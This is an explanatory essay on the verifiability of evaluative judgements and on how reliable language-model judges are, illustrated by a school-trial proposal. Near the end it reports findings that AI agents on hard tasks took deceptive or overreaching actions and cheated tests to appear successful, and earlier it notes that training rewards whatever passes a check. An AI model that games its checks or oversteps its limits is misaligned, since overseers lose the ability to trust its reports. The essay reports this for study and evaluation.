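# Verifiability of evaluative judgements and the reliability of machine feedback on them

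## Evaluative judgements and the machines that make them

An evaluative judgement is a claim about how good, strong, important or promising something is. Teachers make them when they mark essays, referees when they review papers, and funding panels when they choose between grant applications. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make them too. Whether people can rely on these judgements depends partly on verifiability, meaning how easily, quickly and conclusively people can check whether a judgement is right.

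Suppose a researcher drafts a proposal for a trial in schools. She wants to know whether a practice app teaches fractions better than the workbook that pupils use now. Before submitting the draft she gives it to a language model, and the review that comes back contains five objections:

1. The sample-size calculation contains an arithmetic error.
2. The control group is confounded: specialist mathematics teachers work in the app schools and not in the workbook schools, so a difference in test scores could come from the teaching.
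3. The app will not beat the workbook.
4. The argument for why the question matters is weak.
5. The project is less worthwhile than a rival proposal in another field, a survey of coastal erosion.

Anyone can settle the objection about sample size in a minute. The draft's formula for the number of pupils per group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4², where 1.96 and 0.84 reflect the usual tolerances for a false alarm and a missed effect, and 0.4 is the smallest improvement worth detecting, in standard deviations. The formula gives 98, but the draft has 49 because its author forgot to double. Only the trial itself can settle whether the app beats the workbook, and it is hard to say what would settle the question about the comparison with coastal erosion.

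Where answers are easy to check, people can count a machine's errors and train many of them away. But a machine's accuracy doesn't depend only on whether a check exists. A model can get sums wrong that any calculator gets right, and it might turn out to judge arguments fairly well even when nobody knows how to mark them.

### Description, prediction and liking

"The draft plans for 49 pupils per group" is a description. It becomes a criticism only when someone adds a standard, here that a calculation should give the number its formula implies. Reviewers seldom keep description and criticism apart, because so many of their words do both. Philosophers call these thick concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which describes a person as willing to face risk and praises her for it. Similarly, a reviewer who calls a design "confounded"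 is saying that two groups differ in something besides the treatment and that this is a fault in the design. "Worthwhile", in the objection about coastal erosion, is closer to thin concepts such as "good", which evaluate while describing very little, so a reader who doubts the objection has few facts to look up.

The claim that the app will not beat the workbook is a prediction, and by itself it implies nothing about the proposal's quality. A trial that finds no benefit could be very valuable if schools are about to spend heavily on the app. But reviewers do use predictions to support their evaluations, and a judgement of promise always contains one. A reviewer who calls a project promising expects it to achieve something and thinks that achievement would be good.

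Personal liking is different again. A reviewer who finds education research dull has told the author something about himself, and the author cannot show him to be mistaken. The contrast is an old one in the philosophy of beauty. Kant's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) discusses at length, is Canary wine. Two people who disagree about whether it is pleasant do not think each other wrong, whereas someone who calls a thing beautiful thinks that the opposite verdict would be incorrect. The reviewer who calls an argument weak makes that kind of claim to correctness. (The parallel goes no further. On Kant's account a judgement of beauty rests on a feeling of pleasure, and a judgement about an argument had better rest on the argument.)

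A working definition from psychology is similar. Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes*, which draw on work by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reserve the word "judgment" for questions whose correct answer nobody knows, but where it is reasonable to expect that a correct answer exists and that qualified people will disagree only within limits. Both expectations are plausible for the weak argument. They are much less plausible for the choice between fractions and coastal erosion, which may have no single correct answer.

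Part of the problem is the word "good". One standard analysis of "tall" is "taller than some standard that the context supplies", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) considers whether "good" works the same way. If it does, two reviewers can agree about everything in a proposal and still disagree about whether its case is weak, because one judges it by the standard of a small pilot study and the other by that of a national trial. The entry also distinguishes "good" on its own from "good" applied to a kind of thing, as in "a good knife", where our usual purpose for knives supplies the standard. Education trials and erosion surveys serve different purposes, so a judge who ranks one above the other needs a purpose that both serve, such as public benefit per pound. The review in the example does not specify one.

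### Verdict, reasons and advice

Feedback usually mixes a verdict with the reasons for it and advice on what to do next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a formal scheme for machine evaluation that separates these into three outputs: a result (a score, ranking, label or written assessment), an explanation of the reasoning behind it, and suggestions for improving the work.

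The verdict, the reason and the advice can go wrong separately. In the fractions proposal, the verdict is that the control group is confounded, the reason is that the app schools have specialist teachers, and the advice might be to assign the app at random within each school. Suppose the workbook schools turn out to have specialist teachers too, but the app pupils get an extra hour of mathematics a week. The verdict is still right but the reason is wrong, and an author who responds by evening out the teachers will not remove the confound. Or suppose the verdict and reason are both right, but the advice is to drop the control group, which would make the trial worse. Advice also includes a prediction that the work will improve if the author follows it, so testing the verdict does not test the advice.

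### How a machine judge works

A machine judge is a language model that scores, ranks or criticises a piece of work. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidates C and returns a result R. With one candidate the result is typically a score. With two it is a choice between them, and with more it can be a ranking.

The model receives a prompt, a block of text that contains the instructions and the work to be judged. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is typical. It first describes the model as an expert evaluator, then calls for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and then gives the question and the response. The reply must contain step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number. The model continues the prompt a fragment at a time, and the number at the end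 is the score. The same process produces the reasoning and the score, with no separate instrument for measuring quality, which is why the wording of the prompt can matter so much. Some prompts also include examples of work with the verdicts they should get.

Many prompts include a rubric, a written list of criteria by which the judge scores the work. Rubrics come from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require the criteria to be explicit, organised, independent of one another, and checkable one at a time with reproducible results. They also sort rubrics by how finely they divide the task. With a holistic rubric, the judge makes one overall judgement of the fractions proposal. With an analytic rubric, the judge gives separate scores for, for example, design, feasibility and importance. With an atomic rubric, the judge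 answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sample size matches the formula or whether the draft assigns pupils to groups at random.

Questions of that last sort suit the arithmetic error very well, the confounding fairly well, and the weak argument less well. A reviewer can ask whether the draft names somebody who would use the result, but a draft can do that and still argue badly. A finer rubric makes each answer easier to check, but the answers may no longer add up to the quality in question. Chen and colleagues treat the holistic rubric as a forerunner of the rubric proper because it does not break quality into parts.

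The main alternative to scoring each piece of work alone is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two pieces and picks the better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of machine judges, notes that single scores may miss small differences between good answers and are likely to shift when someone replaces the judge with a newer model. Comparisons are steadier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. A funder would need 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair among 100 proposals. A comparison also doesn't show how good the winner is, since a poor proposal can win against a worse one.

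Language models usually choose at random among likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a score of 6 on one run and 8 on the next. A common remedy is to run the judge several times and combine the verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists this as a standard strategy, often with a majority vote. Numerical scores can be averaged instead. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six openly available models score 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. Yusuf repeated the scoring with varied prompts, using ten rounds in one set-up, then averaged the scores and converted them to ranks.

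*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) notes that voting among a model's own verdicts mainly reduces sampling noise. If a model tends to overlook an error such as a missing factor of two, ten runs will mostly return the same wrong verdict, and their agreement will look like confidence.

A developer can also fine-tune the judge itself, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer collects instructions, responses to them, and evaluations of those responses by people or by a stronger model. The developer then chooses a prompt format, for scoring single responses or comparing pairs, and trains the model to produce the recorded evaluation for each prompt.

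Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, went through these steps with about 164,000 examples and scores from 0 to 9. Some of their judges learned to give the score directly. Others learned first to imitate the written reasoning as well as the score, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward for a predicted score ŝ, where the recorded score was s, was

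1 − (ŝ − s)² ÷ 81,

The reward is 1 − (miss²/81), where the miss is the difference between the given score and the reference score, and 81 is the square of the largest possible miss. An exact match earns 1, a miss of three points about 0.89, a miss of nine points 0, and a reply with no valid score −1. The rule deducts little for small misses and much more for large ones, and a computer can apply it instantly. It turns an open-ended question about quality into an exercise with an answer key, and what that achieves depends on where the key came from.

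### Ground truth and proxy outcomes

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires ground truth, meaning answers that someone has decided to count as correct. For the sample size, the ground truth is 98. Most evaluative judgements have no answer this certain, so researchers use the best substitute available, and an answer used as ground truth in an experiment can still be wrong.

Liu and colleagues took the answer key for their experiment from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which they designated the "gold-standard" judge. They used a single consistent authority so that they could compare different judges under controlled conditions. A high score therefore means agreement with gpt-oss-120b. Yusuf used two sets of human scores as ground truth, one from the original reviewers and one from the funding panel members. A model can agree with one group more than with the other, and neither set of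 scores measures how the research turned out.

We often want to know how research turned out, but we can rarely measure this directly. A proxy outcome is a measurable result, such as a citation count, that stands in for the quality we care about. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a scheme from political science that makes this substitution easier to see. Researchers start with a background concept, with all its loose meanings. They narrow it to a precise definition, choose a procedure for measuring what they have defined, and end up with scores. For the fractions proposal, the concept might be the importance of the research, the definition "changes how other researchers work within five years", the procedure a count of citations, and the score 43.

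Each step can change what is being measured. The definition leaves out importance to teachers, and the count includes citations that mention the trial only to dismiss it. A judge that predicted the 43 citations exactly would have shown skill at forecasting citations. Whether it had also recognised important research would depend on how well the count reflects the original concept. Human ratings stand in for quality too, but they are opinions about the work, whereas a proxy outcome is something that happens to it afterwards.

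### Where machine judges are in use

These distinctions mattered little in practice while machine judges mostly graded chatbot answers, but that has changed quickly. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment to date.

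Grant funders are taking different approaches to using AI to assess proposals. On 10 September 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's national research funding agency, announced that it would explore AI-assisted assessment. It is starting with a retrospective trial that compares an AI's conclusions about past applications with the funder's decisions. The trial treats those decisions, good and bad, as the ground truth. On 25 September Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a network with UKRI funding, had already used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person read them. After academics protested, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

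The European Research Council had ruled out anything of the kind in March. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), let reviewers use AI to polish their prose or search for information on a proposal's topic. They forbid reviewers to obtain any assessment of merit from AI, even from a model that runs privately on their own computer, because the council holds that forming a judgement is a human responsibility. Evidence that a machine judge is accurate would not answer that objection, but it would mean that the council was forgoing accurate assessments by upholding it.

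Machine judges also help train other models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes two established sources of reward for training a language model. One is a reward model, a scoring system that developers build from people's preferences between answers. The other is a set of rules that compares each answer with a known correct one, which largely limits it to mathematics and code that a program can check. The paper's own method uses a strong language model to score answers, both on problems with checkable answers and on tasks without them.

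Liu and colleagues did the same with the judges they had fine-tuned, on about 117,000 instructions. To get finer scores than whole numbers, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that gave a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 therefore returned 7.4. Running the judges that reasoned before scoring took four machines with eight graphics processors each, as much hardware as training the model. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, each of which adjusted the model towards responses the judge had scored highly.

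## What makes an evaluative judgement easy or hard to check

Verifiability has several parts, and the objections to the fractions proposal differ in all of them. The most basic part is whether a correct answer exists. The correct sample size is 98 pupils per group, whether or not anyone calculates it. But there may be no correct answer to whether a trial in schools is worth more than a survey of coastal erosion.

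When an answer exists, the expertise needed to reach it varies. Anyone with a calculator can find the missing factor of two, but a reader needs some training in trial design to see why the placement of specialist teachers matters. The cost of checking is also separate from the delay. Reading every earlier trial of fractions apps would be expensive, but a funder with enough money could get the answer by next month. Waiting for next summer's test results costs almost nothing, but extra funding can't shorten the wait.

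A check can also be noisy, meaning that repeating it might give a different result. The 0.84 in the sample-size formula corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations. So if the app is that much better, a trial of the size the formula gives will still miss the improvement one time in five.

Some checks are also easy to fake. An applicant who types "98" into the draft passes the arithmetic check without understanding where the number comes from, and a confident paragraph about the national importance of fractions can make a weak argument look strong. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because training a model against a check rewards whatever passes it.

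Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar list of properties that make it easier to train AI on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Running many checks at once matters for training, but an author with a single review doesn't need it. The list leaves out who is able to do the checking. It also has no separate entry for faking, although a check that is easy to fake won't track quality closely for long.

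### Five levels

These quantities tend to go together, and it is convenient to sort judgements into five levels by what would settle them.

| Level | What would settle the judgement | Objection to the fractions proposal | Who could settle it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | A rule that a calculator or program can apply | The sample size is wrong | Anyone, in a minute |
| Expert inspection | A trained person's examination of the work and its setting | The control group is confounded | A trial specialist with the schools' staffing records, in an afternoon |
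| Later outcome | An event that has not happened yet | The app will not beat the workbook | Anyone who reads the results, once the trial is over |
| Reasoned agreement | Independent verdicts from qualified people, who then exchange reasons | The argument for why the question matters is weak | Several referees, in hours or days |
| No agreed standard | Nothing, until someone supplies a purpose | The project is less worthwhile than the erosion survey | Nobody yet |

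The order only roughly follows difficulty, because a trial takes years but can be fairly conclusive, while a panel can agree in an afternoon and still be wrong.

Many objections also have some parts that are easier to check than others. Staffing records show where the specialist teachers work, but deciding whether they would distort the comparison enough to matter takes trained judgement. Parts of the complaint about the weak argument can be checked too. If the reviewer adds that the draft names no school that would change its teaching in response to the result, the author can look for one in the draft.

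Checking a judgement of promise requires both a later outcome and a standard for how good that outcome was. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a common argument among AI researchers about research taste, the ability to pick ideas that will turn out well. According to this argument, feedback on research taste takes so long that even peer review often can't show how much an idea will matter, and researchers have to wait to find out.

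*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) gives a recent example of how to organise a check based on reasoned agreement. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to test language models on questions in philosophy and AI risk whose answers nobody can verify in practice. Instead of grading conclusions, they collected arguments against various positions and had experts rate each argument's quality using a detailed rubric. For about 50 of the arguments, four to six people rated each one independently, then the raters spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them. This process is slow and expensive for 50 items, and it produces a considered human opinion, which is weaker than a trial result.

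A document can easily hide the differences between levels. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that people will start to publish writing with a checklist of properties that several language models have verified. The sample checklist has columns for Claude, Gemini and GPT, and four rows: the factual claims are accurate, the piece is logically consistent, the central idea is novel, and the writing is readable. The checklist follows the example of mathematics and programming, where people already check proofs with a formal proof checker such as Lean and code with automated tests. But a proof checker applies fixed rules, and nothing comparable exists for most rows of the checklist. To decide whether an idea is novel, someone has to search the literature and then judge whether an earlier idea is close enough to count as the same one. Three ticks in that row would show that the three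 models agree, but would not establish that the idea is novel.

"Hard to verify" therefore covers a mix of cases. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, another LessWrong post, compares the usual division into easy and hard with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader's comment on the post adds that tasks which are merely expensive to verify belong in their own category, because AI will probably take them over much sooner than the rest. That distinction seems right for the fractions proposal, since money can pay for a trial that would answer the question about the app but can't provide a standard for comparing fractions with cliffs.

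### Messy criteria

Anthony DiGiovanni's *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* distinguishes tasks that are hard to verify from tasks with messy criteria, which are standards for doing well that nobody can write down as a rule. People often call a task hard to verify because its criterion is messy, but a task can have either property, both, or neither.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
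| Clear criterion | A chess problem is sound if White can force mate in three moves. A program can try every reply. | A container for nuclear waste is good enough if it stays sealed for 10,000 years. |
| Messy criterion | A joke is right for tonight's audience. No comedian can state the rule, but every comedian can hear the result. | A headteacher has been good for a school's character. People disagree about what to look for and how long to wait. |

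DiGiovanni had found language models useful for feedback on his writing, including a fairly complex philosophical piece, but concluded that this probably doesn't show that their abilities extend to tasks that are hard to verify. His criteria for finding a suggestion reasonable are much fuzzier than whether code works, and he thinks it impressive that models can learn them, but his reaction is easy to observe. A model can become good at making suggestions he likes without becoming good at helping the text achieve its purpose, which in his case was to give readers better-informed views. He expects some correlation between the two, since human advisers rely on it all the time, but it could be weak.

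The model's suggestions may well have improved DiGiovanni's essay. The argument shows only that his being impressed by them is poor evidence that they did.

The distinction also affects what a developer should do about a poor machine judge. If the criterion is messy but easy to check, a rubric will leave something out, so the developer does better to collect examples with verdicts and let the model learn the pattern, much as the comedian learns from laughs. If the criterion is clear but hard to check, the developer can't get more examples with verdicts. Everyone understands what it means for the app to beat the workbook, but a model can't find out whether it does by rereading the draft.

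### Prediction, evaluation and error

When five referees give five different scores, people naturally think that at least four of them are wrong. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) bases its account of human judgement on such differences. It defines noise as variability in judgements that should be identical, such as two judges' sentences for the same crime or two doctors' diagnoses of identical patients.

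For predictions the account has a precise form. Suppose three reviewers predict that the app will put pupils two, three and four months ahead of the workbook, and the trial finds an advantage of one month. Their errors are one, two and three months, and the average of the squared errors is 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.67. The authors' error equation divides this total into two parts:

overall error = bias² + noise²

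The bias is the average error, two months, and its square adds 4 to the overall error. The noise is the scatter of the predictions around their average of three months, and its square adds 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. If all three reviewers had said three months, the overall error would have dropped to 4, even though three months is wrong and the reviewer who said two would have moved further from the truth. So reducing the scatter lowers the overall error whether or not anyone knows the right answer yet.

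According to the book, the equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, because error "depends on the existence of a true value" (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*). If three referees score the argument in the proposal 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, we can measure how much their scores vary, but not how far each score is from a true one. For judgements that nobody can verify, the book advises examining how people reached them, and it holds that noise is undesirable even in these judgements.

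Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of the same book, objects that this exception removes much of what the equation was supposed to support. *Noise* illustrates its theme with shots scattered around a target, and the review asks what would count as a good shot if there were no bullseye. Sentencing, one of the book's leading examples, is an evaluative judgement. The review accepts that widely different sentences for similar crimes are unfair. It doubts that they are all failed attempts to hit one correct sentence. (The equation has a difficulty even with predictions, because it counts overestimates and underestimates equally. If an engineer overestimates the load that a lift can carry, people may die.)

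The objection holds for some kinds of variation and not others. Two referees who apply different standards can give a draft's argument a 4 and an 8 without either being wrong. It is much harder to excuse a referee who gives the same draft a 4 before lunch and an 8 after it, using the same standard and having had no new thoughts about the draft. At least one of those scores reflects something other than the argument. Variation between judges is evidence of error only if we know they were answering the same question. Even when it isn't error, a funder has a reason to reduce this variation, since applicants shouldn't win or lose according to which referee gets their proposal.

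### Hume's qualified judges

None of this settles whether reasoned agreement is a way of finding something out. Referees who agree that an argument is weak may merely share a reaction. David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the best-known attempt to explain how there can be a standard in such cases. It is about poetry and wine, but the structure of its argument applies to refereeing too.

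Hume points out that people treat tastes as equal only when the works being compared are nearly equal. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton would seem as ridiculous as someone who called a pond as large as the ocean. So nobody consistently applies the view that all feelings are equally right. On that view, opinions about matters of fact can be wrong because they refer to something beyond themselves, whereas a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Hume accepts much of this view, including the claim that beauty is not a quality in objects.

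Hume argues that some qualities in objects naturally please people, but that most of us detect them poorly. He says a good judge needs good sense, a delicate perception of small differences, practice, a wide range of comparisons, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five, and the joint verdict of those who do is the standard of taste.

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that if nobody had emptied the barrel, the men's taste would have been just as delicate, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Similarly, a machine judge's verdict can be accurate even when people have no way to verify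 it.

It is hard to recognise a qualified judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* reports an old charge of circularity, that the best works are those the true judges approve, and the true judges are those who approve the best works. Hume can answer this because he defines good judges by their five qualities and holds that whether someone has these is a question of fact. But his answer leads to a regress, because deciding whether a judge's perception is delicate enough and whether her comparisons are the right ones also requires evaluative judgement. The barrel example suggests a partial way out. A referee who keeps finding faults that other people can then confirm has earned some trust on matters nobody can confirm, although skill at finding arithmetic errors may not carry over to arguments about importance.

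Hume also thinks some differences in taste are nobody's fault, because people have different temperaments and live in different times and places. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard can settle such preferences. The encyclopedia entry draws out another source of disagreement, which is that different kinds of work are excellent in different ways. Practice with epic poetry doesn't qualify someone to judge buildings. A panel that must rank a fractions trial against a survey of coastal erosion has a similar problem, since few referees have the practice to judge both, and those who do may still care about different things.

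### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

Philosophers call a dispute like that a faultless disagreement, if such a thing is possible. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines it as a case in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. His example is a pair of people who know the work of Matisse and Picasso well, have thought about it enough, and disagree about who is better. Suppose that two panel members, Amira and Ben, are in the same position over the two proposals. The case for calling their disagreement faultless then has three premises:

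1. Amira believes that the fractions trial is more worthwhile than the erosion survey, and Ben believes that it is not.
2. Both have studied the proposals and reasoned carefully, and nothing they could learn would give either of them a reason to change sides.
3. Someone in that position has made no mistake.

It follows that Amira and Ben disagree and neither is mistaken. Most people find this plausible for some subjects and absurd for others. If they disagreed about the number of chairs in the room, Amira and Ben would assume that one of them had miscounted, and would count again.

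Kölbel then shows that two ordinary principles seem to rule out faultless disagreement on any subject. The first is that "the trial is more worthwhile" is true if and only if the trial is more worthwhile, and likewise for any other claim. The second is that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true. So one of them must be mistaken, Ben if the trial is more worthwhile and Amira if it isn't.

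A defender of faultlessness might reply that this begs the question by assuming that the trial either is or isn't more worthwhile. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement*, gives a version that does without the assumption. Suppose that neither person is mistaken. If Amira's claim were true, Ben would be mistaken in denying it, and by supposition he isn't, so her claim is not true. But then Amira is mistaken in believing it, which contradicts the supposition. So it can't be that neither is mistaken. (Some logicians will accept that conclusion and still refuse to infer that one of the two is mistaken. Kölbel thinks this refusal does little to rescue the original intuition.)

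Every way of explaining their disagreement requires giving up something we would rather keep. One is to accept that Amira or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can discover which. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a person could have all the relevant evidence, reason without a flaw and still end up with a false belief. Another is to reinterpret their beliefs, so that Amira means only that the trial is better by her standard and Ben means only that it isn't by his. They can then both be right, but they no longer disagree. The reinterpretation also distorts what people mean. If Amira rereads the proposals and changes her mind on Wednesday, she will think that her view on Monday was false, even though it is still true that she preferred the trial on Monday.

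Kölbel chooses to revise the principle about mistakes. On his relativist view, a mistake is a belief that is untrue from the believer's own perspective. Amira's and Ben's perspectives can differ about which project is worthwhile, but the rules for counting chairs require everyone to agree.

Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, objects that relativism makes too many judgements faultless. Preferring Mozart to Beethoven may be faultless, but it hardly seems faultless to hold that "Three Blind Mice" is a better piece of music than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Yet if someone's standard of taste ranks them that way, the relativist has to treat the two cases alike. A relativist could reply that a person's standard is what she would prefer after refining her taste. But if refinement makes taste better for everyone, the relativist has conceded that some standards are better than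 others, and if it only means thinking for longer, someone who prefers the nursery rhyme might never change her mind.

Baker's alternative combines the problem with Hume's solution. A claim about artistic value is true if every ideal critic who has a verdict endorses it, false if they all endorse its negation, and neither if they split. Baker doesn't present this as an interpretation of Hume, and according to the encyclopedia entry, Hume denies that verdicts of taste have truth values at all. The drawback of Baker's view is that when ideal critics split, Amira and Ben each believe something that isn't true. Baker can therefore call them faultless only in the sense that their beliefs escape a certain kind of criticism. It isn't enough that both beliefs are justified. One person can have good reason to think that a pint of milk costs 50p in a shop, and another that it costs 60p there, but their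 dispute isn't of the same kind as one about Mozart and Beethoven.

Something like Baker's account fits the two hardest objections to the fractions proposal fairly well. If qualified referees would all judge the argument weak after hearing one another's reasons, then a machine judge can be right or wrong about it, and a panel's agreement is evidence that it is weak. The evidence is imperfect because a real panel may share a prejudice, or may split because one member read the draft carelessly. Even excellent referees would probably stay divided in the coastal erosion case. A machine that ranks the two projects is then making a choice, and calling that choice accurate would add nothing. If the funder names a purpose, the ranking can be accurate, but much of the question becomes a prediction of how well each project will serve that purpose.

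### Is checking easier than producing?

Some writers are more optimistic because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to find. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a large website, but any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. Wei infers that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this the verifier's law. Verifiability helps training because a quick, dependable check allows many useful corrections during reinforcement learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a similar claim about automation and thinks this is why models can surpass experts in mathematics and code while lagging elsewhere.

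Wei himself gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet of bison and broccoli would take years, though anyone can propose it in a second. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading the code line by line. The fractions trial is this kind of preparation, because once someone has run it, marking a thousand predictions about the app takes almost no time.

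Computer science supplies sharper counterexamples. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the product may find it extremely hard to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can decide for every possible program whether it stops. These examples are consistent with the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture doesn't cover cases where checking is the hard part.

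The example of the program that stops has a good practical answer, because a customer doesn't have to decide about every possible program. If she can't tell whether the one she has been given stops, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Referees do this when they return an unclear argument and ask for a clearer one. It works less well when the judge has to assess the work as it stands. It also works less well when the author gains by hiding a fault, because a well-hidden fault doesn't look like a borderline case.

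A flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. It can take weeks to find a security hole in a large program, but once someone points it out, an expert can usually confirm it. Similarly, the fractions proposal's author can check the complaint about specialist teachers by asking the schools. She can't as easily check that the review missed nothing, because that is a claim about every part of the draft. Confirming each of a machine's criticisms therefore shows that those criticisms are sound, but not that the rest of the proposal is.

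Some evaluations are hard to check even when the reasons are laid out. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, also on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that gives someone a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best one for him, given his long-term values. Even if the logic were flawless, he couldn't verify the proof, because it must start from assumptions about what he values, and he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether they are right. A machine's case for preferring the fractions trial to the erosion survey would have the same weakness, because it would have to start from assumptions about what a whole public values.

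Wei's main evidence for the verifier's law is that most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are easy to verify, and that models have solved most of them. But he also notes that benchmarks which are hard to verify struggle to become popular, so his evidence includes few cases that could count against the law. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly argues that tests of long software tasks include too few tasks that are hard to grade, and may therefore overstate what models can do. The law also concerns how easily developers can train a model on a task, but models can gain abilities in other ways. Karpathy allows that they may acquire skills at unverifiable tasks by generalising from other tasks or by imitating people. Judging arguments could be one of those skills, and the law can't be used to estimate how much skill models could gain in these ways.

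More direct evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as finding security holes, making programs run faster and rebuilding existing software. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The agents did significantly worse at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

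The verifier's law predicts this pattern, but METR did not vary verifiability while holding everything else fixed. Strategic tasks also differ from rebuilding a program in how much context they need and how often an agent can try again. The passage from METR's full risk report that Cooper and colleagues quote describes agents as exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and where they can also easily try many approaches, so it does not separate these two features. A grant writer gets few attempts, so a model might struggle with proposals for that reason alone.

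METR's results also concern how well agents do work, which is a different task from judging other people's work. A model that can rebuild a program in a week may not be able to tell whether the program was worth rebuilding. Even when the work was easy to check, agents sometimes passed the check without doing the task. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to, and that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks the agent had cheated the test.

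## How to measure the accuracy of a judge when the truth is uncertain

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a machine judge can assess the argument in a research proposal. Repeatability is the easiest property to measure, by running the judge twice and comparing the scores. The funder can also measure agreement by comparing the judge's scores with referees' scores. Validity, which means that the scores measure the strength of the argument and not something else, is harder to establish. Accuracy, which means that the verdicts are right, is harder still, and a judge can have each of these four properties without the next.

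### Repeatability, agreement, validity and accuracy

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. The answers came from GPT-2, an early and weak model, and nine people scored them too. One of the judges, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. But its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average correlation between any two people was 0.967, so human disagreement doesn't explain the low figure. Both judges are old and small, so these results say little about current models. Still, any judge can score consistently without being accurate, for example by giving every answer a 70.

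A stricter test of repeatability is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the two answers in each comparison. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) did this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

A machine judge's agreement with human raters doesn't establish that its scores are valid. Researchers have mostly defended machine judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human ratings, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that this works only if the human ratings are valid. Their example is SummEval, a popular collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters judged fluency sentence by sentence, on a five-point scale, with five summaries side by side. Later studies gave machine judges other definitions of fluency or none, used other scales,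 and showed them one or two summaries at a time. A correlation between the machine scores and the human ratings doesn't show that either measures fluency.

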